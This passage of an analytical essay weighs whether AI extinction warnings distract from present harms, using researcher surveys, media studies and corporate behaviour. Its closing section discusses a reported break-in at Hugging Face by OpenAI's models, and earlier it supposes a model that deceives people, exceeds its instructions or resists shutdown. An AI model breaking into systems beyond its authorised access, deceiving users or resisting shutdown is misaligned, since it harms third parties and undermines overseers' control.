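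None of this is strong evidence, as the author admitted. The search estimates assume that no hidden factor affected interest in both extinction and the other topics, which is hard to believe in a year when AI was constantly in the news. ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything about AI, so searches for AI bias could have risen and still been lower than they would have been without the warnings. Foundations may take longer than six months to change their plans. The follower evidence is also ambiguous, because some people probably followed Bender for her arguments about extinction rather than out of interest in underpaid data labellers.

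*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that challenges one of the main arguments for existential risk, mentions that the Future of Life Institute received more than 600 million dollars, over five hundred times DAIR's Ford grant. The gap shows how unequal the two sides' resources are, and the critics can fairly feel outspent. But it doesn't show that the donor would otherwise have funded research on discrimination.

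Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the critics' case at greater length. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They also describe how such ideas have influenced policy, citing Yoshua Bengio's appointment in October 2024 to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This influence is real, but they don't measure what it displaced. They name Marc Andreessen among those who helped make existential risk central to American policymaking, although he is one of the best-known opponents of such warnings and his firm campaigned against SB 1047.

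News coverage offers the critics less support, since reporters still wrote about present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news media in 27 countries, found that journalists wrote most about societal risks, such as economic and political ones, followed by risks to legal rights. Existential risk came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk. Allaham and colleagues found that misinformation makes up a larger share of the news about AI risk than of the academic literature.

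Their language had changed, though. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage before and after the chatbot's release and found that the share of language about warnings had grown up to threefold. Unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" also became more common. This suggests a subtler kind of distraction, in which readers hear more about danger in general but less about who faces which harms. The chatbot's release may explain the change just as well as extinction warnings do.

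Searches turned up no study that tracks a legislature's agenda or a funder's budget through 2023 and compares it with what would have happened without the extinction warnings. A study could compare committees that heard testimony on extinction with similar ones that did not, by counting each group's later hearings and bills on discrimination, labour and surveillance.

### Where the 3 percent comes from

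Zhang writes that only 3 percent of AI researchers worry about existential risk, a figure from a survey by University College London (UCL). The survey's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), covered 4,260 researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) later reported the detailed answers.

The UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had written preprints on AI and related fields. The survey ran in English only, from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Roughly 300 respondents worked in China, about 8 percent of those who gave a country. As Tech Brew (2025) points out, the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so the responses reflect researchers' views of much weaker systems.

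The exact question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. These are some of the results:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
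| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Energy and resources | 1.4% |

Malicious use was the most common worry, with barely a tenth of the answers. Extinction accounted for 3.4 percent, bias for 4.5 percent, and AI's energy consumption for a smaller share than bias. A critic who uses extinction's low share to dismiss existential risk would have to dismiss most present harms for the same reason.

The total for extinction, and therefore its rank, also depends on how the team drew its categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more respondents worried about controlling advanced AI. The team had separate labels for "alignment and control", "advanced AI" (2.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent). Added to existential risk, these come to at most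 10.4 percent, about the same as malicious use. That total overstates concern about extinction, since some answers may carry two labels and some worries about control have nothing to do with extinction.

### Why a top worry is not a probability

In hypothetical group A, all 100 researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. They also think AI is already spreading misinformation, so 97 name that or another near-term problem as their greatest worry, and 3 name extinction. In hypothetical group B, also made up of 100 researchers, 97 think extinction is impossible, while the other 3 put the chance at 50 percent and name extinction as their greatest worry.

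| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Name extinction as their greatest worry | 3% | 3% |
| Think there is some chance of extinction | 100% | 3% |
| Median probability | 5% | 0% |
| Average probability | 5% | 1.5% |

UCL's question would give the same result for both groups, even though everyone in one group sees some danger and almost nobody in the other does. Distinguishing the groups would require a question about probability.

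The question format also matters. According to Tech Brew, 77 percent of the UCL respondents chose misinformation when they could tick several harms on a list, compared with the 9 percent who named it unprompted in the same survey.

In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They used three versions of a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the version about people failing to control advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more.

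Respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. When the scenarios are ranked by how many respondents called them an extreme concern, biased AI comes just above a powerful system with the wrong goals. Researchers who saw a real chance of extinction therefore also worried about deepfakes and discrimination, and usually worried about them more. The two surveys agree much more closely than the figures "3 percent" and "5 percent" suggest when each is quoted alone.

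Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in Grace and colleagues' survey after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

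Katja Grace answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95 percent of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have left in disgust. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. She puts the response rate at 15 percent, against 4 percent for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and they analysed only 4,260 responses.

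Grace's defence works well against the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but less well against the suspicion that people say 5 percent when they just mean "unlikely". She mentions an experiment in which other researchers first gave participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of extinction risk fell nearly a millionfold. Grace replies that this result has been found only once, and that many of the researchers in her survey gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to explain as a way of expressing a tiny probability.

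Another reason for doubt is that someone who took a 5 percent chance of extinction literally would probably name it before misinformation as their greatest worry. A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths. Perhaps many AI researchers think extinction is possible but don't worry about it, much as people know they could die in a car crash but worry about smaller things, such as parking.

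A newer survey makes the contrast between present harms and catastrophe look less clear, because its experts evidently think that some of the harms the critics care about could become catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts judge 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. If companies and governments carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe here means roughly a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, far short of extinction. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-replication, scored highest at 21.5 percent. But even with practical safeguards, two other risks also stayed above 10 percent: environmental harm, and inequality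 and unemployment.

### Warnings as marketing

One version of the claim that companies gain from extinction talk is that warnings sell AI. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" both a warning and a pitch deck. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation seventeen days after he published the essay in January 2026. By spring, the company was reportedly hoping for a valuation of $1 trillion.

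The magazine's best point is that calling AI the most consequential technology in history can both warn the public and tempt investors. If China is catching up, investing in an American company also feels patriotic. Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, seem mild for someone who thinks AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

The timing is much weaker evidence. A deal of that size usually takes weeks or months to negotiate, so the essay can hardly have produced it, though Amodei may have chosen a convenient moment to publish. Companies whose leaders play down extinction, such as Meta and Nvidia, have also done very well from AI. The New Republic doesn't treat the warnings as simply insincere. It describes executives who see the danger but can't stop, because their employees would join competitors and their investors would sue.

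A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, so the useful evidence is what companies do when caution costs them money. Publishing a warning costs little, but holding back a finished product means losing sales and perhaps customers. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to hold one back.

Anthropic accepted that cost in April 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although the publicity may have helped its other products. A clearer test would be a case in which a company cancelled the launch of a finished model after its own checks found that the model deceived people and strayed from its instructions.

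Such a decision would be good evidence that the company takes these failures seriously. It would be weaker evidence that the company fears extinction, because customers also don't want an AI system that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A carmaker that delays a car with bad brakes protects both its passengers and its business. Admitting the problem in public might also win the AI company some trust. Still, if the company earned less by shelving the model than it would have by selling it, marketing alone would be a poor explanation for the decision.

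### The break-in at Hugging Face

The TechCrunch discussion that Phoenix Tech relayed also brought up the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. That attack, too, is hard to explain as marketing, and Sean O'Kane thought it was too messy for that. It is just as hard to classify as either a present harm or a future risk.

This was a present harm by the critics' own standards. It had an identifiable victim, and a regulator could hold a company accountable for it, as critical-AI researchers want, without relying on any theory of superintelligence.

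But O'Kane also took the attack as a sign that some companies don't fully understand how their models behave, which is what worries people who fear extinction. The models were nowhere near threatening humanity, but people who worry about losing control see only a difference of degree between a system that breaks into another company and one that resists being switched off.

The break-in therefore fits badly into the categories that researchers have used to test the distraction argument. In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi found that their participants' answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, which justified treating the two as different. If a UCL respondent had named the Hugging Face attack as their greatest worry, the answer could have gone under security or under alignment and control. The attack would fit more easily into Saeri and colleagues' category of dangerous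 capabilities, which covers misuse, accidents and AI with the wrong goals. A regulator who spent a month on the attack would be working on both a present harm and loss of control, so it would make little sense to ask which had distracted from the other.
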